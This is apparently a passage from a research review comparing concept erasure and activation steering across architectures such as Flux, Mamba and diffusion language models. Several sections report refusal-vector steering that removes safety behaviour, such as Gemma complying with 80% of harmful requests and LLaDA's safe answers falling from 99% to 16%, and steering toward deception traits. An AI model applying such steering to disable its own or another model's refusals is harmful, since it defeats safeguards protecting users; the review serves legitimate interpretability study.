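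Following a suggestion and code from UCE's developers, Grebe and colleagues moved UCE to the two places in Flux where its premise still holds, the linear layers that receive the T5 vectors and the CLIP summary before the first block. They couldn't do the same for Stable Diffusion 3, which combines the T5 and CLIP vectors before projecting them. Those combined vectors are still fixed before generation starts, so this looks more like an engineering problem than a failure of the premise. They left out two other methods, Receler and STEREO, because the methods or their existing code did not work on Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.

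The remaining methods train the model, so they need no fixed input, but each needed new settings and a new choice of weights to train. ESD trains a model to move its predictions away from a concept, and EraseFlow works on whole denoising trajectories. Grebe and colleagues' GEM uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. Training moves the edited model's prediction on an unwanted prompt towards the teacher's prediction on a safe prompt and away from the teacher's prediction on the unwanted one.

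The table shows their results on Flux.1 [dev]. The erasure rows give the percentage of images in which a detector still found the concept. The "others kept" rows give the percentage in which it still recognised a related person or character, averaged over three of them.

| | Original | UCE | ESD | EraseFlow | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, prompts from the I2P benchmark | 20.2 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
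| Nudity, plain requests | 77 | 73 | 56 | 42 | 10 |
| Gore, plain requests | 100 | 50 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Albert Einstein | 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Others kept (Einstein) | 100 | 77 | 55 | 58 | 83 |
| Stitch, a cartoon character | 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Others kept (Stitch) | 100 | 95 | 92 | 86 | 93 |

UCE did best overall on the cartoon characters and took about 12 seconds, while the others took a minute or more. It did almost nothing to suppress nudity. Grebe and colleagues credit it with suppressing nudity in 27 of 100 images from plain requests, but the unedited model already produced 23 images without nudity, so the edit accounts for about 4.

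UCE may do well on characters because people usually name them. A prompt for Stitch has to include "Stitch" or something close to it, while a prompt can produce nudity without using any particular word. I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, contains the word "nudity" once.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain requests all included the words "naked person". Grebe and colleagues also tried a longer target, "nudity naked erotic sexual", and 75 of 100 images were still unsafe. But the original UCE matches only the last token of a multi-token concept. If the Flux version does the same, the longer target may not have changed the vector for "naked".

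### Did the edit fail to erase, or damage the model?

Other tests of UCE on Flux had different results. Fan and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images from all 4,703 I2P prompts. The original Flux.1 [dev] produced 605, and UCE cut this to 173, the lowest count of any method they tested. But FID rose from 21.32 to 30.71 and the CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 24.56, so the model became much worse at generating ordinary images.

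In a third test, on the faster Flux.1 [schnell], *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) found that UCE cut detections from 612 to 364 with almost no change in FID.

The studies used different measures. Grebe and colleagues used 931 of the I2P prompts, counted images with at least one detection, and computed FID against the original model's images, so their score of 2.47 for UCE means the edit barely changed the model. But the different measures don't easily explain why one study found a drop of 71% and another a drop of 7%. More likely, the studies applied UCE at different strengths or to different layers, and chose different trade-offs between erasing a concept and damaging the rest. Grebe and colleagues used no preservation concepts.

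Fan and colleagues argue that ported methods remove a concept only partially, which they call "concept residue", because these models lack cross-attention layers. The ported methods they tested left between 173 and 521 of the 605 detections. But EraseAnything++, which they designed for these models, left 182, more than UCE. Its advantage was image quality, with an FID of 21.67. Without results for the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1 under the same test, we can't tell how much of the residue comes from the architecture.

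Different research groups also report different results for the same method. The earlier version of EraseAnything++ cut detections from 605 to 199 in its developers' tests, but from 612 to 408 when Konovalova and colleagues tested it on Flux.1 [schnell]. Grebe and colleagues found that it reduced unsafe images from 20.2% to 17.7%.

Fan and colleagues did remove concepts from Flux with a simpler intervention. They zeroed the columns of the joint attention matrix that belong to the target word, which stops other tokens from drawing on it. A misspelling such as "soccerrs" brought the concept back, because the columns then belonged to different tokens. Flux evidently still takes much of a concept from the tokens that name it, even without separate cross-attention layers.

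### Steering Flux

The lack of cross-attention layers also affected steering. An earlier method, CASteer, added directions to the output of those layers, so Konovalova and colleagues had to find another place to add them.

They chose to steer the text stream as it leaves each of the 19 double-stream blocks. Their argument compares a prompt with the concept to one without it. Suppose the text stream is a single number. Without the concept, it enters a block as 1 and the block adds 1, so the output is 2. With the concept, it enters as 3 and the block adds 2, so the output is 5. For the prompt without the concept, steering only the block's update makes the block add 2 instead of 1. The output is then 3, because the input still lacks the difference of 2 that earlier blocks wrote. Steering the output itself reaches 5.

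This argument applies when researchers steer only one block. If they steer every block, the stream entering the later blocks has already moved, so the mismatch should be smaller. In practice, the choice between steering the attention output and the block output mattered only moderately. On Flux.1 [schnell], steering the attention output left 97 detections with an FID of 34.5, while steering the block output left 85 with a lower FID of 32.3, each at the higher of its two strengths.

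The direction is an ordinary contrastive one. For nudity, the researchers used 135 pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". They averaged the differences in activation separately at each block and token position and scaled each result to length one. To erase the concept, they subtract it:

$$\tilde X = X - \gamma\,\eta\,c\;v.$$

$\gamma$ is a base strength, $c$ is the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept, and $\eta$ comes from a linear probe that estimates whether the concept is present in the activations. If either $c$ or $\eta$ is zero, the model runs unchanged. The method also steers the CLIP summary vector, which reaches the blocks by a separate route.

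On the new architecture, the probes distinguished prompts with each concept from prompts without it, using held-out prompt pairs at the first denoising step. Their AUROC averaged 0.95 and was 0.77 at the worst block.

The table shows the number of I2P detections and the FID for ordinary captions on Flux.1 [schnell]. Concept Ablation (CA) is a fine-tuning method that redirects a concept towards a neutral one.

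| Method | Nudity detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 612 | 31.63 |
| ESD | 426 | 31.88 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 32.89 |
| UCE | 364 | 31.65 |
| CA | 342 | 31.81 |
| SHIFT | 105 | 31.91 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, where Grebe and colleagues couldn't run UCE, SHIFT cut detections from 267 to 29. It also erased the cartoon dog Snoopy there, lowering his CLIP score from 29.19 to 18.80 while keeping five other subjects within 0.1 of their original scores.

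SHIFT can suppress a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. Konovalova and colleagues found that only 72 of the I2P prompts name nudity in any form. On the other 4,631, steering removed 73% of the nudity detections on Flux.1 [dev]. When prompts called Snoopy "Charlie Brown's dog", steering lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 24.55 to 17.01.

The direction found at the first denoising step worked as well as a separate direction for each step. Steering only the first two of four steps had nearly the full effect, while steering only the last two had little effect, similar to masked diffusion language models.

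The directions also carried over between two versions of Flux without a fitted map. Flux.1 [dev] produced 156 detections when steered with directions from Flux.1 [schnell], compared with 152 with its own directions and 605 unsteered. The two models' nudity directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for a different concept. This is object transfer, but the two models are closely related and share an architecture, so it doesn't show that unrelated generators share directions.

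### Limits of the steering result

The tests don't compare the chosen direction with a random vector of equal size. Checking that other characters are preserved partly substitutes for that comparison, but the two gates already shrink the push on unrelated prompts. In the Snoopy erasure test, the CLIP gate was completely closed on 47% of the prompts for other subjects. Those subjects may have survived because the method hardly acted on their prompts, which is good for a safety filter but weak evidence that the direction itself is specific to Snoopy.

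Some of the quality figures are also inconsistent. One comparison lists an FID of 33.9 for attention steering that left 122 detections, and another lists 68.72 for what seems to be the same run, since the counts match in every category.

Steering is less precise on small details. Steering to remove hats reduced the share of images with a hat from 90% to 48%, but only at a strength that changed much of the rest of the picture.

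Unlike UCE, ESD and GEM, SHIFT also leaves the weights unchanged, so the concept is still in the model and anyone with a copy can run the model without steering. This might not matter to a company that runs Flux on its own servers, but it matters when the weights are public.

### Which method needed more adapting?

UCE kept the same objective and solution, and only the matrices it edits changed. Steering kept the same recipe for finding a direction, but it needed a new location, a second push on the CLIP summary, a probe and a prompt gate. By that count, steering needed at least as much adapting as UCE did. The gate was optional for erasing a single concept, since 85 detections remained without it and 105 with it.

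Steering still did better on nudity, with 105 detections against 364 for UCE in the only direct comparison here. On named characters, UCE worked about as well as any method, but SHIFT's tests on Snoopy didn't include UCE. For artistic styles, the comparison depends on the artist. On Flux.1 [schnell], a judge model recognised Van Gogh's style in 20% of images after steering and 23% after UCE, but recognised the style of Kelly McKernan, a modern artist, in 30% and 62%.

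None of these studies ran the same method on both Stable Diffusion 1 and Flux with the same benchmark, so we don't know how much effectiveness either kind of method lost in the move to Flux. In the SHIFT comparison, the developers also tuned their own method for Flux but ran the baseline with public settings.

Steering had a practical advantage because it could be applied at either of two places inside the blocks, while UCE had to go back to the text input. But the claim that UCE can't work in the inner blocks may be too strong. The rank-one fact edit handles inputs that depend on earlier layers by averaging them, and an editor could do the same in Flux's double-stream blocks by averaging over prompts, images and early denoising steps. SHIFT's results make this plausible, since one direction per block was enough for the whole generation. Single-stream blocks would be harder to edit because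 their matrices also process image tokens, so an edit there could damage images unrelated to the concept. None of these studies tried editing the inner blocks this way.

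## Why might directions recur when components do not?

Directions may recur because models trained on similar data learn the same concepts, or because most language models share a design that favors encoding concepts as directions. Components may vary because different parts can compute the same function. Part of the difference may also come from testing methods, because researchers recompute a direction in each new model but often look for a circuit's parts by name. These explanations could all be true, and the last two have the most direct support.

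### Models may learn the same concepts

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different designs, training goals and data are converging on one statistical model of the world. If they are right, a refusal or truth direction recurs because every capable model has to draw that distinction, whatever components it uses.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many odd ones.

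Huh and colleagues also worked out what the shared representation might be in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two things, such as two words, tend to occur near each other. It does best when the dot product of their vectors is

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

If "doctor" and "hospital" occur together four times as often as expected by chance, their dot product should be log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. A model trained on pictures would have the same dot product for the matching pictures if every word corresponded to exactly one picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this condition, since no picture matches a sentence about believing in free speech.

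The evidence is about which examples a model places close together. For each example $i$, researchers find its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and count how many the two sets share:

$$M_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues gave language models Wikipedia captions and vision models the matching images, then compared the models' representations. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. But the score for this overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers leave open whether that is a strong match.

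Other measures compare all the examples at once. The most common is CKA (centered kernel alignment):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations on the same examples, after subtracting the averages. The CKA score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either model's activations doesn't change it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wide models get high scores by chance. For unrelated random vectors with $d$ numbers each, measured on $n$ examples, CKA is about $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.5 when $d$ and $n$ are equal. Deeper models also score higher when researchers report the best-matching pair of layers, because they have more pairs.

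Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They shuffled the pairing of examples, recomputed the score many times, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores. The convergence measured by CKA largely disappeared. The agreement on nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction for choosing the best layers may have removed the trend, so overall convergence remains unsettled.

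It matters for steering which of these measures survives, because a contrastive direction has to separate two groups of examples that may be far apart. Even if two models agree on which examples are close neighbours, a direction in one may not have a counterpart in the other.

In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (October 2026) measured how similar two sets of activations were before and after fitting a linear map between them. They ran images of 16,384 objects from two sky surveys through image models of five kinds and several sizes. Without a map, the two surveys' activations shared 2.2% of their ten nearest neighbours, against 0.3% by chance. Fitting a ridge regression from one survey's activations to the other's raised the overlap to 4.2%. In all five kinds of model, the overlap with the regression grew faster with model size than the overlap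 without it.

A rotation can't change which examples are closest by angle, so the gain had to come from stretching some directions more than others, or from shifting the activations. In the idealised argument, two models with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. But Hoy and colleagues' maps were far from rotations, and most of the gain came from a small share of the directions (a median of 4.8%). Their result suggests that larger models become easier to translate between without coming to share one geometry. The overlap was still tiny, though, and each comparison used the same kind of model on two views of the same objects, so none tested whether Mamba matches a transformer.

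*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' vectors align but rejects the Platonic reading. It argues that a probability distribution over events isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Methods that transfer directions don't depend on settling this, because they need two models' activations to correspond to each other, regardless of what they correspond to outside the models.

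The evidence from steering is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues found that truthfulness and sentiment directions kept 93% to 101% of their effect when transferred between base models, which have had no chat training, and instruction-tuned models, once the map included relevant prompts. That fits the idea that the training text supplies the concepts. But model size made little difference to their refusal results, while convergence should make larger models easier to match.

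If shared data are the cause, two transformers trained on very different text should have fewer directions in common than a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found that overlap in data and tasks makes models more similar. A decisive experiment would measure steering vectors and probes as well as similarity scores.

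### A shared design may reward directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode many concepts as directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict version adapted from earlier work by Park and colleagues. In this version, a concept is linear if the difference between the vectors of two words or contexts that differ only in that concept always points the same way. If gender is linear, for example, "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman".

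The last step of a language model gives a reason to expect this. The model compares its final vector $f(x)$ for a context with a vector $g(y)$ for each token:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator, so

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big).$$

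Suppose a context doesn't indicate gender, and the male word is three times as likely as the female one, whether the word is royal or not. Then the dot product of the context's vector with "king" minus "queen" must be log 3, and so must its dot product with "man" minus "woman". If the two dot products match in every context of this kind, the two differences are equivalent in those contexts, so gender has a single direction there.

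Real text rarely has such evenly matched odds, so Jiang and colleagues also looked at training. They held the context vectors fixed and trained the token vectors by gradient descent, the usual method. Learning that a female word almost never follows a male context amounts to separating two groups of examples. Gradient descent converges to the single direction that separates them by the widest margin, so the difference between the vectors of any two words that differ in gender comes to point along it. In simulations, linear directions appeared even when they generated the relationships between concepts at random.

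Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear encoding results from how models learn probabilities and doesn't depend on the architecture. This would explain much of the pattern, because transformers, Mamba, RWKV and masked diffusion language models all turn a final vector into token probabilities in the same way.

*All or None* (2024) studies whether models that assign the same probabilities to every next token must also have the same linear properties, and uses the answer to explain why such properties are so common. It does not explain why they arise in the first place.

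The weakness of Jiang and colleagues' theory is that it describes only the end of the network. Their mathematical model is a lookup table with no layers, while most steering works best in the middle layers. The residual stream could connect the middle to the end, because whatever a middle layer writes is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it. If a layer writes a concept in the form the last step uses, later layers don't have to convert it. This extension of the theory is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues did not prove it.

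The tuned lens also relies on this shared design, since it needs residual blocks that normalise their input. Nearly all recent transformers have such blocks, but the original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition. Paulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the reasoning behind the method would apply to that earlier design.

Usama and Chang found evidence that design alone can make models look alike. They compared 14 instruction-tuned transformers on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for the same designs with random weights. The models' width could explain much of the 0.864, because unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers would score about 0.84 on 800 examples. But overlap on the nearest-neighbour measure, which barely has this problem, was also higher between untrained models (59%) than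 between trained ones (44%).

On this measure, training made the models less alike, which doesn't fit well with convergence. But this result doesn't show that the design produces useful directions, because an untrained model can't refuse a request, and the similarity between untrained models may mostly reflect which prompts share words.

Image generators offer some evidence that the final step is not essential. Flux predicts images rather than tokens, yet Konovalova and colleagues could read and steer concepts in its text stream. But that stream starts from the output of a separate text encoder, T5, so its directions may come from there. Models also store some things in ways that no single direction captures. For example, *All or None* mentions tokens arranged in circles.

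Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the training data and changing the design, for example by training a language model without a residual stream. Directions in the middle layers should become harder to find or use if the explanation is right, but should survive if shared data are the cause.

### One function can have several implementations

Two networks could add days of the week by different methods and get the same answers. The days are numbered from 0 to 6, and counting starts again at 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 = 2. The days can be placed in order around a circle, one seventh of a turn apart, with day 0 at angle 0. If the two days being added are at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the answer is at $\alpha + \beta$.

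One way to find it is to multiply the coordinates of the two points:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

with a similar formula for the sine. Another is to average the two points and double the angle of the midpoint. Days 5 and 4 are at 257° and 206°, and their midpoint is at 231°. Doubling gives 463° (before rounding), which is 103° after a full turn, the position of day 2.

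Both methods use the same circle, so a probe for the circle would work in either network. But the first method needs components that multiply one input by the other, while the second adds the inputs and operates on the sum, so the first network's circuit wouldn't be found in the second.

Two networks can also run the same algorithm with different parts. Suppose network A has one unit holding $x_1$ and another holding $x_2$, and it adds them. Network B has a unit holding $x_1 + x_2$ and another holding $x_1 - x_2$, and it outputs the first. Removing the second unit removes $x_2$ from A's output but doesn't change B's. Yet $x_1$ has a direction in both networks, (1, 0) in A and (0.5, 0.5) in B. In general, if B's activations are an invertible matrix times A's, every direction in A has an equivalent in B that averaging over examples will find, but a single unit or head in A need not have an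 equivalent unit or head in B.

This explains why directions recur when components do not, and it fits findings in real models. Xu's six small transformers differed only in their random seeds, yet they used different heads to recall the same code word. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the usual ones are removed. Huh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that models with the same outputs on their training data can still differ internally.

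Usama and Chang looked for such differences by removing single attention heads in six models. Removing the most damaging head changed 43% to 63% of the correct answers in four of the models and 20% in the other two. They attribute the gap to whether heads share keys and values, and warn that findings may not carry over between the two designs. That explanation is doubtful, because the group they label as ordinary attention includes two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 1 2B, whose heads also share keys and values. The results do show that some models can depend on a single head much more than others do, but each figure comes from only 30 problems.

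Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a probe could first tell whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should carry over, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't. This matches where directions have carried over best. Armstrong and colleagues mostly used the middle layer for refusal, while Syed used the last layer, and those mapped directions failed the specificity controls. But CKA ignores only rotations and rescaling, so a low score doesn't rule out a good fitted map between the late layers.

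The main gap in this explanation is that nothing forces two implementations to be related by a matrix. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) that, in simple linear networks, similarity in what networks compute can be entirely unrelated to similarity in how they represent things. If models could vary freely, the directions could become curves or disappear, so something else, such as shared data or a shared design, must prevent that. Implementations also vary only within limits, since induction and the suppression of repeated names recur in many transformers.

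On school maths problems, Usama and Chang's models were more alike on the problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on those that most of them failed (0.76). In the other three subjects the order was reversed, though only slightly for common sense. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones, but they call this an after-the-fact explanation that needs its own test. The days-of-the-week example shows that even simple sums can have two methods. Researchers could test whether the number of possible methods matters by choosing tasks where they know that number and training several copies of a model on each. If it does, circuits should recur more often on tasks with fewer methods, while directions should recur about equally well on all of them.

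### Rebuilding a direction is an easier test

A steering vector can work under weaker conditions than the linear representation hypothesis requires. Suppose two pairs of sentences differ only in politeness, and the differences between their activations are (2, 1) and (2, −1). These differences aren't parallel, so politeness doesn't meet the strict definition of a linear representation. But adding their average, (2, 0), will probably still make the model more polite. Any two groups of examples with different average activations have a contrastive direction, whether or not the model uses it.

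Researchers also usually get several attempts at finding a direction that works. Paulo and colleagues reported the layer where steering had the largest effect, and in the LLaDA experiment, researchers tried directions from every layer and several token positions before keeping one. If the claim is that head 6 of layer 9 moves names, researchers get only one attempt in a new model, and the claim will usually fail.

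The gap narrows when both kinds of method can be adapted to the new model, as the circuit search and the fact edits in Mamba showed. Directions also fail when they are transferred without adaptation, as LLaDA's refusal vector did in Llama 3.

This can't be the whole explanation, because several attempts don't guarantee success. A rebuilt direction works only if the model uses the information represented along it. Steering the early layers of Gemma 2 2B had no effect, and random vectors hardly changed refusal in Armstrong and colleagues' tests.

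A direction also takes much less work to rebuild than a circuit, which may partly explain why directions carry over more readily. To test this, researchers could rebuild a direction and a circuit in each of several copies of a model, using the same effort and the same measure of success for both. Any head would count as a match if it does the same job. If the weaker test is the cause, most heads should have a counterpart and the gap between directions and circuits should nearly close. If the copies use different algorithms, some heads will have no counterpart, however long the search.

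### How a steering vector acts on later layers

People can steer a model without knowing its circuits, but the steering still works through those circuits. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces the effects of adding a refusal vector to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

They treated the steered and unsteered versions of a model as the two runs in an activation-patching experiment. Since a refusal takes many tokens, they estimated each connection's effect at every token of the reply where the two versions would choose differently. They then kept only the most important connections and held the rest at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer recovered 85% of steering's effect on the model's choice of tokens.

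The researchers also trained two other refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama, using different methods. The vectors for the same model pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. A method therefore doesn't have to find one exact refusal direction, because many vectors can work if the same later components respond to them.

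To see which part of attention matters for steering, Cheng and colleagues steered models while keeping either the attention weights or the values as they were without steering. Freezing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, and freezing the values reduced it by 64%. With steering, Gemma complied with 80% of harmful requests, compared with 74% when the weights were frozen and 6% when the values were frozen.

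A short calculation shows why the weights matter so little. Suppose a head gives weights $a_i$ to the tokens, and a matrix $W$ turns each token's activation $h_i$ into what the head writes. If researchers add the same vector $s$ at every token, then, leaving out normalisation, the head's output is

$$\sum_i a_i\,W(h_i + s) = \sum_i a_i\,W h_i + W s,$$

because the weights sum to one. A head that splits its attention 0.7 and 0.3 between two tokens adds $0.7\,Ws + 0.3\,Ws$, and a head that splits it evenly adds the same total. The push doesn't depend on where the head looks. It does depend on $W$, which belongs to that particular head.

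Reading $Ws$ through the unembedding matrix showed what some heads did with the vector. One head in layer 16 of Gemma turned all three refusal vectors into words close in meaning to "forbidden", even though one of them had no recognisable meaning when read directly. Part of the effect also went through the MLPs. Removing the vector from their inputs reduced steering by 45%, but the researchers didn't study the MLPs closely.

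This helps explain how steering can carry over while circuits don't. Researchers can use the same procedure to find a vector in each model, and each model's own heads and MLPs turn it into a refusal. The researchers don't have to identify those components, but the vector would do nothing without them. The components can be in different places and work in different ways from one model to the next, as long as some of them respond to the vector.

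The study covers only refusal, at one steering layer in each of three transformers. In Mamba, a vector added at every token builds up in the recurrent state, whereas an attention head would average over earlier tokens with weights that sum to one. Tracing a steered Mamba model in the same way would show whether its steering also depends on a small set of connections.

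## Is the pattern a product of the cases tested?

The pattern is partly a product of the cases tested. When researchers rerun a method from scratch on a new architecture, component-based methods usually work too. Directions have a clear advantage only when researchers transfer a result from one model to another, and nearly all successful transfers have been between transformers. Researchers have also mostly tested directions on concepts that are easy to steer, in models with thousands of numbers per activation.

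### Both kinds of method on the same test

The table lists the main experiments by the sense of transfer they tested. "Stream" means the residual stream, and "same text" means the compared models learned from the same text collection.

| Sense | Method | What changed | What stayed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Steering and probes, Paulo and colleagues | Recurrence replaced attention | Stream, unembedding, same text in one pair | Probes as accurate as in a transformer, steering somewhat weaker |
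| Procedure | Lens steering, Wang and Reid | Recurrence replaced some or all attention | Stream, unembedding | Models named the new concept, but two-hop answers rarely changed correctly |
| Procedure | Lens swaps, Wang and Reid | Ouro runs its layers four times | Stream, attention, unembedding | 38% success, against 42% in an ordinary transformer |
| Procedure | Refusal steering, *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | LLaDA fills in masks in parallel | Stream, attention, unembedding | Safe answers fell from 99% to 16% |
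| Procedure | Steering, Zhang and colleagues | Experts replaced MLPs | Stream, attention, unembedding | True answers rose 1.2 points, or up to 17.6 with routing protected |
| Procedure | Steering, Konovalova and colleagues | Joint attention replaced cross-attention | Separate text encoder | Nudity detections fell from 612 to 105 |
| Procedure | Circuit search, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Recurrence replaced attention | Stream, unembedding | Circuit with 88% accuracy, mostly unexplained |
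| Procedure | Fact edits, Sen Sharma and colleagues | Recurrence replaced attention | Stream, unembedding, same text | Worked over a range of layers |
| Procedure | Attention knockout, Endy and colleagues | Recurrence replaced attention | Stream, unembedding | Worked, though the convolution may leak information |
| Procedure | Fact edits, Maksimov and colleagues | Experts replaced MLPs | Stream, attention, unembedding | 82% to 98% on edited prompts, 38% to 87% on rewordings |
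| Procedure | Fact edits, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* | Model fills in masks in parallel | Stream, attention, unembedding | Weak on rewordings |
| Procedure | Concept erasure, Grebe and colleagues | Joint attention replaced cross-attention | Separate text encoder | Removed characters, barely reduced nudity |
| Object | Refusal direction through a map, Armstrong and colleagues | Transformer family and size | Stream, attention, unembedding | 54% of the native effect, or 102% with task prompts |
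| Object | Misalignment direction through a map, Syed | Transformer family | Stream, attention, unembedding | 6 of 12 transfers worked, none of them specifically |
| Object | Refusal direction without a map, *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | LLaDA to Llama 3 | Stream, attention, unembedding | No measurable effect |
| Object | Nudity direction without a map, Konovalova and colleagues | Version of Flux | Nearly everything else | 156 detections, against 152 with native directions |
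| Object | Named heads, Xu | Random seed | Everything else | Different heads in each copy |
| Finding | Best steering layer, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Transformer family | Stream, attention, unembedding | 29% to 40% of the way through Llama, 50% through Qwen |
| Finding | Where answers become readable, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | Recurrence replaced attention | Stream, unembedding | Same late rise |
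| Finding | Most important head type, Xu | Transformer family | Stream, attention, unembedding | Different in all three models |
| Finding | Induction algorithm, Wang, Ge and colleagues | Recurrence replaced attention | Stream, unembedding, same text | First half matched |
| Finding | Sites of factual recall, Sen Sharma and colleagues | Recurrence replaced attention | Stream, unembedding, same text | Same two sites, but no specialised part at the early one |

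The evidence that directions carry over to new architectures comes mostly from the procedure rows, where researchers recomputed everything in the new model, while the evidence that circuits don't carry over comes mostly from the object and finding rows, where researchers looked for the same heads or the same types of head. The gap is smaller when researchers test both kinds of method in the same way.

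On procedure transfer, all six direction-based methods had a clear effect in the new design, although looped models, mixture-of-experts models and Flux each needed a change to the method. Four of the six component-based methods also had a clear effect. The other two, fact edits in masked diffusion models and concept erasure in Flux, worked only partly. There are only six cases of each kind and the scoring involved some judgement, so a difference of two doesn't mean much. Researchers may also be more likely to publish adaptations that worked, which would inflate the success rates of both kinds.

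Directions did better on object transfer, but components faced a harder test. Armstrong and colleagues could translate a direction through a fitted map, while Xu checked whether the same heads mattered in another copy of the model. None of these experiments translated a component through a fitted map. A rank-one fact edit would be the easiest to try, because it consists of one vector that detects the subject and another that changes the output. Researchers could fit one map between the inputs to the two models' matrices and another between the outputs, then translate each vector with the matching map.

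Findings transferred unevenly for both kinds, as the table's last rows show. Some findings about directions carried over between transformers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used lens scores from Gemma 2 2B to predict which of the paper's narrow concepts would steer well in other models. The rank correlation with actual steering was 0.85 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.88 in Llama 3.1 8B.

So the remaining gap is mainly in object transfer between transformers. Every direction that worked in a different kind of language model was one researchers had rebuilt for that model. All the language models in the table also have a residual stream and a linear unembedding, which may be what produces usable directions.

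### Which concepts researchers tested

Most steering experiments use broad two-way contrasts, such as refusal versus compliance or positive versus negative sentiment. Circuit studies mostly use tasks with several steps and one right answer, such as choosing the correct name. Comparing the two therefore mixes the type of method with the difficulty of the behaviour. When Wang and Reid tried to change an intermediate step in a two-hop question, steering mostly failed in both Mamba and the transformer.

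Steering is much less reliable for some concepts than for others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. They computed each contrastive direction from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For comparison, Bas and Novak prompted the same model to show each behaviour.

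| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Steering also made the answers less relevant and less coherent. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the prompting baselines, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. The ranking of categories is less certain than the table suggests, because personas reached higher peaks than personality traits in a separate description of how scores changed with steering strength. Public figures did worst there too.

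Using one layer for all 50 behaviours may explain some of the failures. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful single direction often exists but takes many trials to find. They searched over layers and strengths for 20 concepts, including narrow ones such as describing everything in terms of cooking, in three transformers. The best layer varied by concept. Before any steering, they measured how well the contrastive differences from different prompts agreed at each layer, then searched only the 15 layers with the most agreement. Getting within 5% of the best result then took 8.2 trials on average, down from 13.7.

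Some concepts remained hard to steer even after the search, because their direction changes with the question. Robertson and colleagues measure this by granularity:

$$G = \frac{\text{average similarity between differences from the same question}}{\text{average similarity between all differences}}.$$

Suppose each of two pairs of prompts gives the difference (1, 0) on one question and (0, 1) on another. Of the six possible pairs of differences, the two that share a question have a similarity of 1 and the other four have a similarity of 0, so the overall average is 1/3 and $G$ is 3. The average direction, (0.5, 0.5), is 45 degrees from the correct direction for either question.

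Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (correlation −0.46), and granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Many failures at a fixed layer are probably search failures, but a better search doesn't find one good direction for every concept.

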